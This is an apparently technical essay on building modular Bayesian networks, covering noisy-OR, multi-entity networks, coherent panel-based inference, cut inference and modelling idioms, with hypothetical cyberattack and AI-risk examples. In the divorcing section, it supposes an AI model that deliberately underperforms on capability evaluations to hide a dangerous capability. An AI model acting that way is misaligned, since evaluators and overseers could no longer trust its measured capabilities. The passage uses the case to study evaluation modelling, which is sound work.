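The best-known combination rule is noisy-OR. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, called its link strength, and the effect occurs if at least one cause succeeds. A further number, the leak, is the probability of the effect when none of the modelled causes is present. In the version that Renooij and van der Gaag (2019), in *The Hidden Elegance of Causal Interaction Models*, use, the formula is:

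P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × the product of (1 − link strength) over all causes present

Let phishing have a link strength of 0.3, an exploit attack 0.5, and the leak be 0.05 (all invented). The probability of a breach is then:

- with neither cause: 0.05
- with phishing only: 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335
- with an exploit attack only: 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525
- with both: 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.6675

A leaky noisy-OR saves little with two causes, where it needs three numbers instead of four, but with ten causes it needs 11 instead of 1,024. This saving has made the rule popular in medicine. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (1995) describes a diagnostic network, CPCS-BN, that uses a leaky noisy-OR for every causal influence.

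The teams must agree on what a link strength means. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, used a different convention, in which the expert gives the probability of the effect when only one modelled cause is present. That probability already includes the leak, so the formula has to remove the leak from each cause's number before combining them. If 0.3 and 0.5 were given under this convention, the probability with both causes would be 0.632. *Building Decision Models*, a set of slides by Druzdzel, notes that the two conventions are mathematically equivalent but require asking experts different questions. If the phishing team asks one question and the exploit team asks the other, the software will combine their answers without reporting an error.

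Most software expands the 11 numbers into the full table before calculating, which removes the computational benefit. Renooij and van der Gaag avoid this by adding the causes one at a time along a chain of small tables, much as a modeller can combine attack pathways in stages. Ten causes then need 38 table entries, most of them zeros and ones. The chain is also easier to revise, because each link strength appears in only one small table, whereas changing one link strength in the full table alters 512 rows.

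### When causes do not act independently

Noisy-OR assumes that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (Heckerman and Breese, 1994) describes a wider family of such rules, in which the order of the causes does not matter and the impact of each does not depend on which others have already acted.

*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) defends the noisy-OR assumption for medicine, arguing that a disease is usually enough by itself to cause its symptoms. Henrion tested the assumption on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. For one symptom with three possible causes, a plant pathologist had supplied all 18 probabilities directly. A version of noisy-OR with five numbers came close to them, differing by at most 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This is encouraging, but it compares noisy-OR with one expert's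 judgement, not with data on trees.

Noisy-OR looks less suitable in other fields. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das (2004) says that parents seldom act independently in the networks of interest, and software based on that work has been used mainly for defence problems. Attacks on computer systems are more like defence problems than problems with apple trees. For example, stolen credentials and a software flaw may each be useless alone but dangerous together, which noisy-OR cannot represent.

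A shared defence causes a less obvious error, as it did with the two attack pathways. Suppose the company's monitoring stops both phishing and exploit attacks in half of all months, and in the other half, phishing succeeds with probability 0.6 and exploit attacks always succeed. The average link strengths are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the true probability of a breach when both causes are present is 0.525, not 0.6675.

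The remedy is to make monitoring a parent of breach and apply noisy-OR separately in each state of monitoring. Both teams then have to supply two link strengths instead of one. Laskey and Mahoney treat the activity of a missile unit similarly.

Under noisy-OR, if phishing and exploit attacks are independent to begin with, they stay independent once the analyst learns that there was no breach, so then learning of an exploit attack does not change the probability of phishing. Fenton, Noguchi and Neil (2019), in *An Extension to the Noisy-OR Function to Resolve the 'Explaining Away' Deficiency*, regard this as a fault. Their correction changes only the probabilities for when every cause is present.

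### Situation-specific networks

A library may hold thousands of fragments, most of them irrelevant to any one query. Mahoney and Laskey (1998), in *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks*, define a situation-specific network as one containing only the queried variables and those on paths connecting them to the evidence.

Suppose the analyst knows that a phishing campaign hit company K in March and wants the probability of a breach. The library also has fragments on the phishers' motives, on exploit attacks and on the losses that follow a breach. The software can leave out the motives because they affect a breach only through the phishing campaign, which the analyst has observed. It can leave out the losses because the analyst has neither observed them nor asked about them.

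Exploit attacks affect the probability of a breach, but their contribution does not depend on the evidence, so the software can include it in the leak probability. If an exploit attack occurs in 20% of months, the new leak probability is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.145. The probability of a breach given phishing is then 1 − 0.855 × 0.7 = 0.4015, exactly as in the larger network.

Mahoney and Laskey give four conditions under which this construction works for every question:

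- Every variable is resident in at least one fragment in each context (apart from variables that only describe the context).
- Where several fragments define the same variable, they meet the requirements of its combination rule.
- Every identifying attribute of a parent is also an attribute of its children.
- The links between variables contain no cycles.

A library that meets all four defines a unique probability distribution in each context, and the construction always ends with an answer that agrees with that distribution. A weaker property, query completeness, is enough to answer a single question, and it allows gaps in the library that cannot affect the answer. For instance, if nobody has written the fragment on phishers' motives, the analyst can still get 0.4015, because the observed campaign d-separates the motives from the breach. A team building a large AI risk model could therefore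 answer some questions long before finishing the library.

The third condition fails when the number of actors is unknown. For example, if "breach (company, month)" has the parent "attack (agent, company, month)", a question about company K in March specifies the company and the month but no agents. The software then has to decide which known agents to include and whether to postulate new ones. Mahoney and Laskey left most of that problem to later work.

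Their method also requires upkeep. Storing the combined leak of 0.145 saves work the next time somebody asks a similar question. But if the exploit team raises its link strength from 0.5 to 0.7, the stored number should become 0.183, and the software has to track every stored result that the change affects. Mahoney and Laskey found that graphs changed little once experts had supplied them, but judged this upkeep relatively burdensome for libraries that need regular updates. A library on AI risk would need regular updates.

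### Multi-entity networks and relational models

*Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (Laskey, Mahoney and Wright, 2001) introduced multi-entity Bayesian networks to handle uncertainty about which entities exist and how they are related. Each type of variable is resident in exactly one fragment, which later work calls its home fragment. The home fragment contains a rule that works for any number of parents, instead of a fixed table. In da Costa and Laskey's example, the probability that a starship faces unacceptable danger is 0.925 with one hostile Cardassian ship in range, rises with each additional ship and reaches 1 at four.

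A model can include a variable for whether an entity exists. An analyst could add a suspected AI agent with a 40% probability of being real, and later evidence would raise or lower that probability. A variable can also depend on its own value at an earlier time, so the model can represent attackers and defenders responding to each other month by month without creating a cycle.

Laskey and da Costa (2005) state in *Of Starships and Klingons* that the language can define a probability distribution over the possible situations described by any consistent theory in first-order logic with a finite list of axioms. First-order logic is the standard logic of statements about "every" and "some", such as "every agent has an operator". Da Costa and Laskey report a proof that a joint distribution exists if, besides some technical conditions, each variable has one home fragment, no variable influences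 itself, every chain of earlier values ends after finitely many steps, and the probabilities given by the rules approach a limit as the number of parents grows. The situation-specific network may still be infinite, but under further conditions the software can then build a series of finite networks whose answers approach the correct one.

Probabilistic relational models start from a database instead. A company might keep one table of AI systems, one of operators and one of incidents, with links between their records. The modeller states once how, for example, an incident's severity depends on the system involved, and the software applies that statement to every record. *Probabilistic Frame-Based Systems* (Koller and Pfeffer, 1998) describes an early language of this kind, which also allows uncertainty about which entities exist and how they are linked. Inference translates the model into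 a standard Bayesian network, so the usual limits on clique size still apply. Renooij and van der Gaag note that relational models often produce variables with many causes, for which calculation with full conditional probability tables soon becomes infeasible.

Da Costa and Laskey point out that relational models cannot express every statement of first-order logic and support only limited dependence on earlier values. These limits may not matter for a company with a complete register of its own AI systems.

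### The cost of not knowing which entities exist

If agents are interchangeable, a network needs only one extra variable to represent uncertainty about how many there are. Suppose that one, two or three agents attack a company, with each number equally likely, and that each agent has a link strength of 0.3. With a leak of 0.05, the probability of a breach is 0.335 for one agent, 0.535 for two and 0.674 for three, which gives an average of 0.515.

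The amount of computation rises steeply when the analyst has to work out which agent produced which piece of evidence. Three alerts can be divided among attackers in five ways, and ten alerts in 115,975. Laskey and colleagues give a military example with about 80 vehicles and 90 vehicle reports, where four reports can be picked as the first platoon in more than 2.5 million ways. They conclude that exact construction is typically intractable for such problems.

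Laskey and colleagues screen the possibilities before building the network. Vehicles in the same platoon stay close together, so the software can ignore groups that are too spread out. A cluster of ten nearby vehicles has only 210 possible groups of four. Simple rules called suggestors then pick promising groups, and the Bayesian network evaluates only those. The version they had implemented compared each suggested match only with the possibility that it was a false alarm. They report no error rates for this design.

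The screening works only if related evidence is close together in space and time. AI agents that attack over the internet can be far apart, and copies of one agent can act from many places at once. The screening might use timing, shared servers or similar code instead of distance, but an attacker can disguise all three. If the screening discards the correct grouping, the network never evaluates it, even if the teams built their fragments carefully.

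### Do shared variables break encapsulation?

Neil and colleagues object that Laskey and Mahoney's fragments do not respect encapsulation. Several fragments can define the same resident variable, so whoever writes one fragment has to know about the others to choose a combination rule. Neil and colleagues allow an exception for a rule that treats all parents equally, whatever their type and value, but think such a rule would be very difficult to devise.

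The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Laskey and Mahoney attach the rule to the variable rather than to any one fragment, so a team that adds a fragment does not have to choose a rule, but it may still need to know a good deal about the other fragments.

| Combination rule | Effect of adding a fragment for the same variable | What its author must know |
|---|---|---|
| Simple combination | The software reports an error | That the variable already has a fragment |
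| Default combination | More specific probabilities replace the general ones | Which probabilities the new ones will replace |
| Noisy-OR | One more cause contributes to the effect | What the leak covers, and whether the causes overlap or interact |

Noisy-OR comes close to the exception that Neil and colleagues describe. It uses the same formula for every cause, though all the variables must be binary, and the exploit team can add its link strength without seeing the phishing team's. But all the fragments share the leak. If the library at first contained only phishing, with a leak of 0.145 that already allowed for exploit attacks, someone must lower the leak to 0.05 when the exploit fragment is added. Otherwise, the model counts exploit attacks twice, and the probability of a breach given phishing rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

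Two teams may also describe the same events under different names, such as "phishing" and "credential theft". If each link has a strength of 0.3, noisy-OR would count the events twice and raise the probability from 0.335 to 0.535. The software would report no error in either case, so someone has to review all the causes of a shared variable together.

Multi-entity networks remove the shared definition by giving each variable a single home fragment. Laskey and colleagues present this as a simplification, not an answer to the objection, but it makes one team responsible for the rule, the leak and the list of causes. Adding another AI agent of a familiar kind then requires no editing, because the rule already accepts any number of them, but a new kind of attack requires a change to the home fragment for breaches. The team that discovered the attack may not maintain that fragment.

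## Formal limits: when separately built modules do not fit together

Koller and Pfeffer's separation result assumes that every dependence between modules passes through their interfaces. Teams that work separately are especially likely to break this assumption by overlooking a cause that their modules share, because each module can look correct without it.

### Omitted shared causes

In the earlier example, two attack pathways took their input from one capability node. Suppose two teams now build the pathways separately. Each team averages over the attacker's capability inside its own module and passes on only the probability that its attack succeeds, 0.074. Both probabilities are correct, but whoever assembles the model has no capability node to connect and so treats the attacks as independent.

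| Question | With the shared capability node | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given pathway succeeds | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Expected number of successes | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Probability that both succeed | 0.0123 | 0.0055 |
| Probability that at least one succeeds | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Probability that B succeeds, given that A has | 0.166 | 0.074 |

A shared cause makes successes cluster, so two successes and no successes both become more common, while the expected number stays the same. A model that omits the cause therefore understates the chance of two successes and slightly overstates the chance of at least one. In that model, evidence about pathway A does not change the estimate for pathway B.

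The errors grow with the number of pathways. With ten pathways, the model without the capability node gives a probability of 0.54 for at least one success, but the correct figure is 0.40. For five or more successes it gives 0.0004 instead of 0.0098, too low by a factor of 24. A company that wants to know whether it will be breached at all would get an overestimate, and a government preparing for many simultaneous attacks would get a severe underestimate. Whether such a model is cautious or optimistic therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer. If the pathways competed, for instance because attackers had enough staff for only one at a time, the errors would be in the opposite direction.

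Restoring the missing dependence adds parameters that have to be estimated. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. With a common parent such as capability, experts don't have to assess each pair, but they do have to estimate the parent's effect on every module. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling the dependence.

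Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, describe a practical rule for cases where experts strongly disagree about whether a dependence exists. The modellers include the dependence at first, unless the consensus is that its effect is weak. Later rounds of model building usually resolve the disagreement. If they do not, a sensitivity analysis can usually show whether the dependence makes a meaningful difference.

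### Links that pass only marginal distributions

A marginal distribution gives the probabilities of one variable's states, but not how that variable relates to others. If two marginal probabilities of success are both 0.074, the probability of joint success can be anywhere from 0 to 0.074, and the probability of at least one success can be anywhere from 0.074 to 0.148. Narrowing these ranges requires a further assumption.

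Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, illustrate this with two panels of food safety experts. One panel estimates the probability that a food is contaminated. The other has to estimate the probability of adequate quality controls separately for contaminated and uncontaminated food. If it supplies only an overall probability, nobody can reconstruct the joint distribution. The panels therefore need to agree on the structure before building their models, or it may be impossible to combine the outputs.

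Current software makes this mistake easy to make. At least one commercial package lets users link an output node in one network to an input node in another, separately built network. By default, the link copies the source node's marginal distribution. The other options transmit less information, either a summary statistic (mean, median, variance, standard deviation or percentile) or a single state.

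Suppose a team uses such links to connect a capability network to two pathway networks, and connects both pathway networks to a breach network. The diagram now shows the shared cause, but the result is the same as if the team had left it out. Each pathway network receives a probability of 0.3 and passes on 0.074. The breach network then combines the two pathways as if they were independent, giving a probability of 0.143 for at least one success. If the analyst enters high capability as an observation, the answer becomes exact (0.36) because capability is no longer uncertain. A test with known capability would therefore not reveal the fault.

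In an object-oriented Bayesian network, by contrast, both pathways share a capability node, so the model keeps the joint distribution. Teams whose software passes only marginals can get the right answer by calculating each pathway's probability of success at each level of capability, 0.20 and 0.02, and combining the pathways before averaging over capability.

In some systems, modules have passed on even less than a marginal distribution. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, European institutes developed RODOS, a decision support system for nuclear emergencies. Its modules covered the release of radioactive material, the spread of that material through the air, and the exposure of people, animals and plants. Some modules were statistical, some used fuzzy logic and many were deterministic. According to Smith and colleagues, one of whom was heavily involved in the work, each module ended up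 passing the next a single list of mean values, which discarded the uncertainty.

Passing only the mean can be badly misleading when harm is not proportional to its cause. Suppose a release is equally likely to be 0 or 100 units, and people are harmed only above 60. The mean is 50, so a module that receives only the mean would predict no harm, although the chance of harm is one half. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) has an appendix on a related shortcut, replacing a joint distribution of probabilities with the expected value of each one, and includes a worked example.

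For some questions, though, simple summaries are enough. Smith and colleagues show that if the total loss is a sum of separate losses, each proportional to one variable, the panels need to pass on only their means. This is why the expected number of successful attacks was correct even without the capability node. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) notes more generally that comparing policies often requires only a few averages, such as means and variances, which panels can exchange quickly even in a huge system. Modellers need to know which questions the system will answer before they decide what its links should transmit.

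### When panels of experts can work separately

The probabilities in a table are themselves uncertain. A panel that gives an attack step a 0.4 chance of success might think anything from 0.2 to 0.6 plausible, and would revise its estimate as data arrived. Smith and colleagues ask under what conditions several panels can each revise their own numbers without consulting the others and still produce a coherent whole.

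They developed their theory for integrating decision support systems, which combine models from different fields to compare policies. Their main application after RODOS was food poverty in the UK, which involves crop scientists, supply chain experts, nutritionists and sociologists, among others. They argue that nobody could vouch for the full joint distribution in such a system, and that a single overarching model would soon be out of date because the panels constantly revise their parts.

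All panels must first agree on the variables and on which depend on which, an agreement called the structural consensus. The system is then coherent, or "sound", if one imaginary person, the "supraBayesian", could adopt each panel's beliefs about that panel's own subject without contradiction. It is "distributed" if the supraBayesian needs only the beliefs that the panels reach on their own.

Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018) proved in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* that, given this consensus, four conditions on the evidence behind the panels' probabilities are sufficient. The examples of failure in the table are hypothetical.

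| Condition | What it requires | How an AI risk model might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Commonly separated | Given the evidence that everyone shares, learning one panel's true probabilities would not change beliefs about another's | Both sets of probabilities depend on how fast AI progresses, which nobody knows |
| Separately informed | The evidence that a panel collects bears only on its own probabilities | One test measures malware writing and evasion together |
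| Cutting | No panel has used evidence that another panel would also want | The phishing panel uses incident data that would also inform the panel on defences |
| Delegable | All usable evidence is either shared or held by the panel responsible for that subject | A finding about evasion stays with the malware panel |

The proof adds the evidence in stages. At the start, the panels' probabilities are independent given the shared evidence. Adding one panel's own evidence keeps them independent, because it bears only on that panel's probabilities. Adding the other panels' evidence then doesn't change the first panel's conclusions, and delegability ensures that no relevant evidence is left out. Panels that pooled all their evidence would therefore reach the same conclusions as panels working alone.

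A second theorem covers new data. Under a mild technical condition, a system that starts out sound and distributed stays so if and only if the likelihood (the probability of the data, as a function of the unknown probabilities) splits into one factor per panel:

L(θ₁, …, θₘ | data) = L₁(θ₁ | data₁) × … × Lₘ(θₘ | dataₘ)

Here θ₁ stands for the first panel's unknown probabilities and data₁ for the part of the data that it uses.

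Complete records meet this requirement because, if a dataset gives the attacker's capability and the result of every step for each attack, each panel can update its own tables from the relevant columns. Partial records may not meet it. Suppose a database shows five breaches in 100 attacks but not where the other 95 failed, and a breach requires two steps to succeed. The data suggest that the product of the two probabilities is about 0.05, but 0.1 and 0.5 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.1. If one panel later learns that its step succeeds half the time, the other should change its estimate to about 0.1, so the two panels can no longer work separately.

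This is a likely problem for AI risk. Jackson and colleagues report that historical data often show that an incident occurred but give no details of the tools or AI capabilities involved.

Leonelli and colleagues give another example of shared data, with 100 observations of two events that together expose the public to contaminated food. Each event occurs 50 times, but they occur together only five times. If each panel sees only its own event, both estimate a probability of 0.5, and the combined estimate for exposure is 0.25. Someone who saw the whole table would estimate about 0.05. However, the panels had agreed that the events were independent once their probabilities were known, and under that assumption even the whole table would give about 0.25. The data therefore contradict the agreed structure, so dividing the data between the panels is not the only problem. Neither panel could have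 detected this contradiction from its own half of the data.

Randomised experiments are easier to divide among panels. Smith and colleagues show that if the arrows represent causes, an experiment that sets a variable's parents and records the result gives information only about that variable's table. A controlled trial of how much an AI model helps novice hackers could therefore update one module without changing the other panels' work.

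### Who owns a shared variable

Two panels may also need the same variable. In the food system, flooding can disrupt both production and distribution. If the production and distribution panels forecast floods separately, the system loses its coherence. Barons and colleagues recommend moving flood risk from both modules to its own panel, whose forecast the others use as an input. The production and distribution panels then need to report their results for each level of flooding. If they average over floods first and pass on only marginals, the combined model loses the dependence that flooding creates between production and distribution.

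In an AI risk model, attacker capability would be an obvious candidate for its own panel. Another option is to give one of the existing panels authority over the shared variable and have its neighbour supply only probabilities conditional on that variable. (Neil and colleagues' reconciliation idiom is a standard pattern for a related case, in which two models of the same variable have to agree.)

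Similarly, Smith and colleagues require a single panel to be responsible for all instances of a class, because those instances share the same tables.

The theory also restricts what the panels may use as evidence. They must agree on a protocol for admitting it, similar to those Cochrane reviews use for medical trials, and the protocol must exclude or delay data that would make two panels' estimates depend on each other. Smith and colleagues accept that the result is conservative. A panel might have to leave out an unpublished study it finds compelling, although it can use excluded evidence to check the system's conclusions. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, a strict protocol could exclude much of the most recent evidence.

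These theorems show what separate panels need to agree on, but there is little evidence yet about how often real projects meet the conditions. By 2015 the food project had prototype models for about 40% of its food categories, and Barons and colleagues still described their 2020 system as a proof of concept. Smith and colleagues consider it challenging to handle cases where every module performs well but the data contradict the overall structure. They suggest comparing the system's predictions with what happens after a policy takes effect, but this comparison is impossible for catastrophes that have never occurred.

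### Cutting off a doubtful module

Evidence entered in one module of a Bayesian network can spread errors as well as information to the others. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) reviews cutting feedback, or cut inference, which stops a doubtful module from influencing the rest.

The basic case has two modules. Data x inform a shared quantity θ₁ through a trusted module. Data y depend on both θ₁ and a second quantity θ₂, through a module that may be wrong. The two methods differ only in the first factor:

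- Full inference: P(θ₁ | x, y) × P(θ₂ | θ₁, y)
- Cut inference: P(θ₁ | x) × P(θ₂ | θ₁, y)

Cut inference estimates the shared quantity, θ₁, from the trusted data alone. It then estimates everything else in the doubtful module as usual, without revising the estimate of θ₁. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) notes that this also preserves the meaning of θ₁. In full inference, a fault in the doubtful module can pull θ₁ towards whatever value best compensates for the fault, so that a variable named "capability" no longer measures capability.

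In the pathway example, suppose that careful testing supports the 0.3 probability of high capability. An incident database that often attributes attacks to the wrong cause then reports that pathway A has succeeded. Full inference treats the report as correct, which raises the probability of high capability to 0.81 and pathway B's chance of success from 0.074 to 0.166. Both increases are spurious if the report is wrong. Cut inference leaves the figures at 0.3 and 0.074, but if the report is right, the team has discarded useful evidence and its estimate for B is less than half of what it should be.

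Before any attack, the cut model still gives a probability of 0.0123 that both pathways succeed, because both depend on the same capability node. The cut only prevents evidence from the incident report from updating that node. A marginal-only link also removes the forward dependence, so it would give 0.0055.

*A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes semi-modular inference as a compromise that reduces a doubtful module's influence without removing it. One way to do this is to raise the likelihood from that module to a power between 0 and 1, which the modeller must choose. A success at pathway A is ten times as likely if capability is high as if it is low (0.20 against 0.02). With a power of one half, this ratio falls to about 3.2, so a success at A raises the probability of high capability to 0.58 and B's chance of success to 0.12.

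Comparing the cut and full results can help to find faults. If the two are incompatible, *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) proposes replacing the suspect module's likelihood with another measure of fit to see whether the conflict disappears. A large difference is not proof of an error, though, because a correct model should produce the jump from 0.3 to 0.81 after a genuine success.

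Cut inference also requires the team to know which module to distrust. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* analyzes only cases where the second module alone is wrong. In AI risk models, the capability tests may be as doubtful as the incident reports. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* lists further difficulties, including defining a module in general, choosing between cut and full inference, and computation that is harder than for ordinary Bayesian updating.

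### Modules that influence each other

If attackers and defenders respond to each other and each side is a separate module, the modules form a cycle, which the 1997 object-oriented language does not allow. *Structured Representation of Complex Stochastic Systems* (Friedman, Koller and Pfeffer, 1998) extended the language to allow many such cases.

They observed that a cycle between two objects often disappears when one looks inside them. In their example, a client program sends a query to a server, which sends back a result. Each object influences the other, but the query does not depend on the result it produces. The original language treats every output of an object as dependent on all its inputs, and so rejects the model. In the extended version, each output comes with a list of the inputs it depends on. If these lists are accurate and the resulting graph has no cycles, the model defines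 a single probability distribution. Whenever someone combines two objects, the software can use the lists to check for cycles without examining the whole flat network.

Friedman and colleagues introduced dynamic object-oriented Bayesian networks, which can represent repeated interaction. Like Bangsø and Wuillemin's later notation, these networks combine a model of the initial state with a rule for moving from one time step to the next. The software unrolls the model into time slices, each with its own copy of every changing variable, so attacks and defences can each depend on the other's state in the previous month without forming a cycle. Experts need to supply the transition rule only once, however many months the model covers.

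The computation is harder to contain. Suppose that the attacker and the defender each have ten binary variables that depend on their own values in the previous month, and that each side sends the other one binary variable a month. There are two obvious ways to divide the calculation:

- By object: the attacker's interface contains a copy of both exchanged variables for every month. Over one year that makes 24 variables, with about 17 million combinations. Over two years it makes 48 variables, with about 280 trillion.
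- By time: the boundary between one month and the next contains the 20 variables that carry over, with about a million combinations. This does not grow with the number of months, but if each side had 20 such variables, there would be about a trillion.

The computation required therefore grows exponentially with either the number of time steps or the size of one step. Independence among the boundary variables seldom reduces it, because after the first few steps almost all of them are correlated through their shared past. Dividing the model into one module per side suits separate teams, but this is the division that becomes infeasible as the model covers more time.

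Friedman and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. An approximation by Boyen and Koller treats the states of the subprocesses as independent at the boundary, with an error bound that depends on how strongly the subprocesses interact. It suits weakly connected processes better than attackers and defenders who watch each other closely. Another option is to update slow processes less often. For example, a traffic model that tracks cars 30 times a second does not need 30 copies of the weather for each second.

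Processes that interact rarely also have fewer possible histories to consider. If two processes exchange three binary variables every month for a year, there are 2^36, or about 69 billion, possible histories of the exchange. If they interact in exactly two of the twelve months, there are only 4,224, because there are 66 ways to choose the months and 64 possible exchanges for each choice. A model in which defenders overhaul their systems twice a year could therefore be manageable even if one with monthly adaptation is not. The 1998 paper proposes these savings but reports no measurements of them.

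Time slices also complicate the division of work among panels. Smith and colleagues state that panels cannot update separately in a general dynamic Bayesian network, and recommend a narrower type, the multiregression dynamic model, in which each variable depends on its own past and on its parents, and the graph of parents stays fixed and has no cycles. This works for a chain such as food production, distribution, availability and health. But if attacks are already a parent of defences, defences cannot influence later attacks, so one panel might have to take charge of both variables.

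Jackson and colleagues think time-indexed variables and explicit feedback are technically feasible in AI risk models, but expect them to add many parameters and much uncertainty. Their alternatives are agent-based simulation, which directly represents the actions of individual attackers and defenders, and static models that teams frequently update or replace. Workshop participants feared that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

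## Practitioners' evidence: idioms as reusable reasoning patterns

Theorems about modules apply to an existing graph. Choosing the variables and arrow directions is a separate problem, and much of the practical advice on it comes from Martin Neil and Norman Fenton, who have built Bayesian networks for real applications since the 1990s. They recommend idioms, which are small graphs that represent common types of reasoning and that a modeller can copy and relabel. Most of the evidence that idioms work comes from their own projects and those of close colleagues.

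### How the idioms arose

Neil, Fenton and their collaborators built networks to predict, among other things, the reliability of military vehicles and the quality of software in consumer electronics. They also took part in SERENE, a European project in which six organisations, including Électricité de France and TÜV Hamburg, used Bayesian networks for safety assessment. After analysing "many dozens" of networks, Neil and colleagues concluded that a handful of patterns were enough to build them all. The experts they worked with repeatedly struggled to decide which way an arrow should point, whether a statement was uncertain at all, how much detail to include, and whether two competing models could be combined.

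The project's *SERENE Method Manual* treats idioms as the first of two levels of reusable structure. Its examples include a "process-product" idiom for the stages of software development. Neil and colleagues later presented it as the cause–consequence idiom.

The modeller matches part of an expert's description to an idiom and gives the idiom's nodes specific names, so that "true value" might become "defects in the software". An idiom has no probabilities, but once the modeller fills in the probability tables, the result can serve as an object in an object-oriented network.

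| | What it contains | Where a modeller can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom | A graph with generic names | Any subject that involves the same type of reasoning |
| Fragment | Specific variables and their probabilities | Other cases in the same subject |
| Class | A graph and its tables, behind an interface | Wherever a model needs an identical part |

Neil and colleagues argue that a fragment may be only a loose group of variables, which the modeller has to interpret each time. But each use of an idiom is a separate copy, so a team has to revise every copy by hand, which it wouldn't have to do with classes.

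### The five idioms

The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Idiom | Graph | Mistake it helps to prevent | AI risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional/synthesis | Parts → whole | Treating a definition as a cause, or giving one node too many parents | Number of attacks, loss per attack → total loss |
| Cause–consequence | Input → output | Pointing the arrow from the clue to the conclusion | Attacker's skill, AI assistance → working exploit |
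| Measurement | True value → estimate ← accuracy | Confusing a score with the thing it measures | Dangerous capability → evaluation score ← quality of the evaluation |
| Induction | Population rate → past observations; population rate → forecast ← differences in context | Applying a track record to a case it does not fit | Incident rate of earlier AI agents → forecast for a new agent ← how much the new agent differs |
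| Reconciliation | Model A's value → agreement ← model B's value | Forcing two models of one quantity into a single meaningless table | Capability predicted from training → agreement ← capability inferred from separate skills |

### Definitions and divorcing

Velocity is defined as distance divided by time, so in the definitional/synthesis idiom, arrows run from distance and time to velocity, although neither causes it. Neil and colleagues found that this non-causal pattern was one of the most common in their networks. When the definition is exact, software can fill in the probability table from the formula, and experts need not supply any probabilities.

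The same idiom covers divorcing, an earlier method of shrinking a large table by adding summary nodes. Suppose A has three parents, B, C and D, and all four variables have four states. The table for A then has 4^4 = 256 entries. The modeller adds a four-state node, S, which summarises C and D and replaces them as a parent of A. The two resulting tables have 4^3 = 64 entries each, or 128 in total. (Neil and colleagues print 64 as the total, which is the size of only one table.) Because each set of four probabilities adds up to one, experts must supply 96 numbers instead of 192.

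Divorcing is valid only under an exchangeability condition: combinations of C and D that give S the same state must have the same effect on A, whatever the state of B. In Neil and colleagues' example, A is a set of test results, B is the safety of the system, and S is the quality of testing, which depends on the testers' competence (C) and the product's complexity (D). Poor testing must therefore have the same effect on the test results whether it was caused by incompetent testers or a very complex product.

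AI evaluations could easily violate this condition. An evaluation may be poor because the evaluators lack skill or because the AI model deliberately underperforms. Suppose that evaluators miss a dangerous capability 50% of the time if they are unskilled and 90% of the time if the model hides it. A single row for "poor evaluation" can hold only one miss rate, say 70%. If the prior probability of the capability is 0.5 and false alarms never occur, a clean result should reduce that probability to 0.33 with unskilled evaluators and to 0.47 with a model that underperforms. The network with the merged row gives 0.41 in both cases. The two causes are interchangeable if the model lacks the capability, since every result is then clean, but the condition must also hold for capable models.

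### Causes and measurements

The cause–consequence idiom follows the order of events, so the input exists before the output or at the same time. The process that turns the input into the output needs no node of its own, because the output's probability table describes it. In one example, the quality of a software supplier and the difficulty of the problem both influence the number of failures. The same rule determines which is the input in the earlier example of the weather and the cold hand.

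In the measurement idiom, the child node is an estimate of its parent, and a separate node represents the estimate's accuracy. Neil and colleagues apply it to software testing, where finding few defects may mean that the product has few defects or that the tests were poor.

An evaluation of a dangerous AI capability has the same structure. Suppose that the capability is present with probability 0.3, and that the evaluation is good with probability 0.6. A good evaluation detects the capability 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, and either gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where the capability is absent. The probability of the capability is then:

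- before the evaluation: 0.30
- after a clean result: 0.13
- after a clean result from an evaluation known to be good: 0.04
- after a clean result from an evaluation known to be poor: 0.24

A model that used the score in place of the capability could not make these distinctions.

### Learning from similar cases

The induction idiom estimates a rate from past cases and adjusts it for differences between those cases and the new one. For example, a testing organisation may have a good record on ordinary commercial software, but an assessor may doubt that the record applies to safety-critical systems. If an expert remembers the overall record but has no database, three nodes are enough: the past record, its similarity to the present case, and the forecast. Neil and colleagues add that most networks don't need to show this reasoning, because the modeller can put the learnt probabilities into the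 relevant tables.

The adjustment for dissimilar cases can affect the forecast more than the data do. Suppose that 98 AI agents have each run for a year without a serious incident. If every incident rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of an incident for one more agent of the same kind is 0.01. Neil and colleagues suggest that if the past cases are very dissimilar, the forecast might be a uniform distribution, which for a yes-or-no event means a probability of 0.5. A 10% chance that the new agent is that different raises the forecast to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Most of this comes from the 0.5, which is a poor way to express ignorance about a rare event, so experts should choose the fallback estimate themselves.

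### Reconciling two models

Sometimes a network contains two legitimate models of the same quantity. Neil and colleagues give the example of fault tolerance, the ability of equipment to keep working when something fails. A good development process makes fault tolerance more likely, and features such as error checking and error recovery partly define it. In their view, a single probability table conditional on all these parents would not make sense, because it would mix causes with components.

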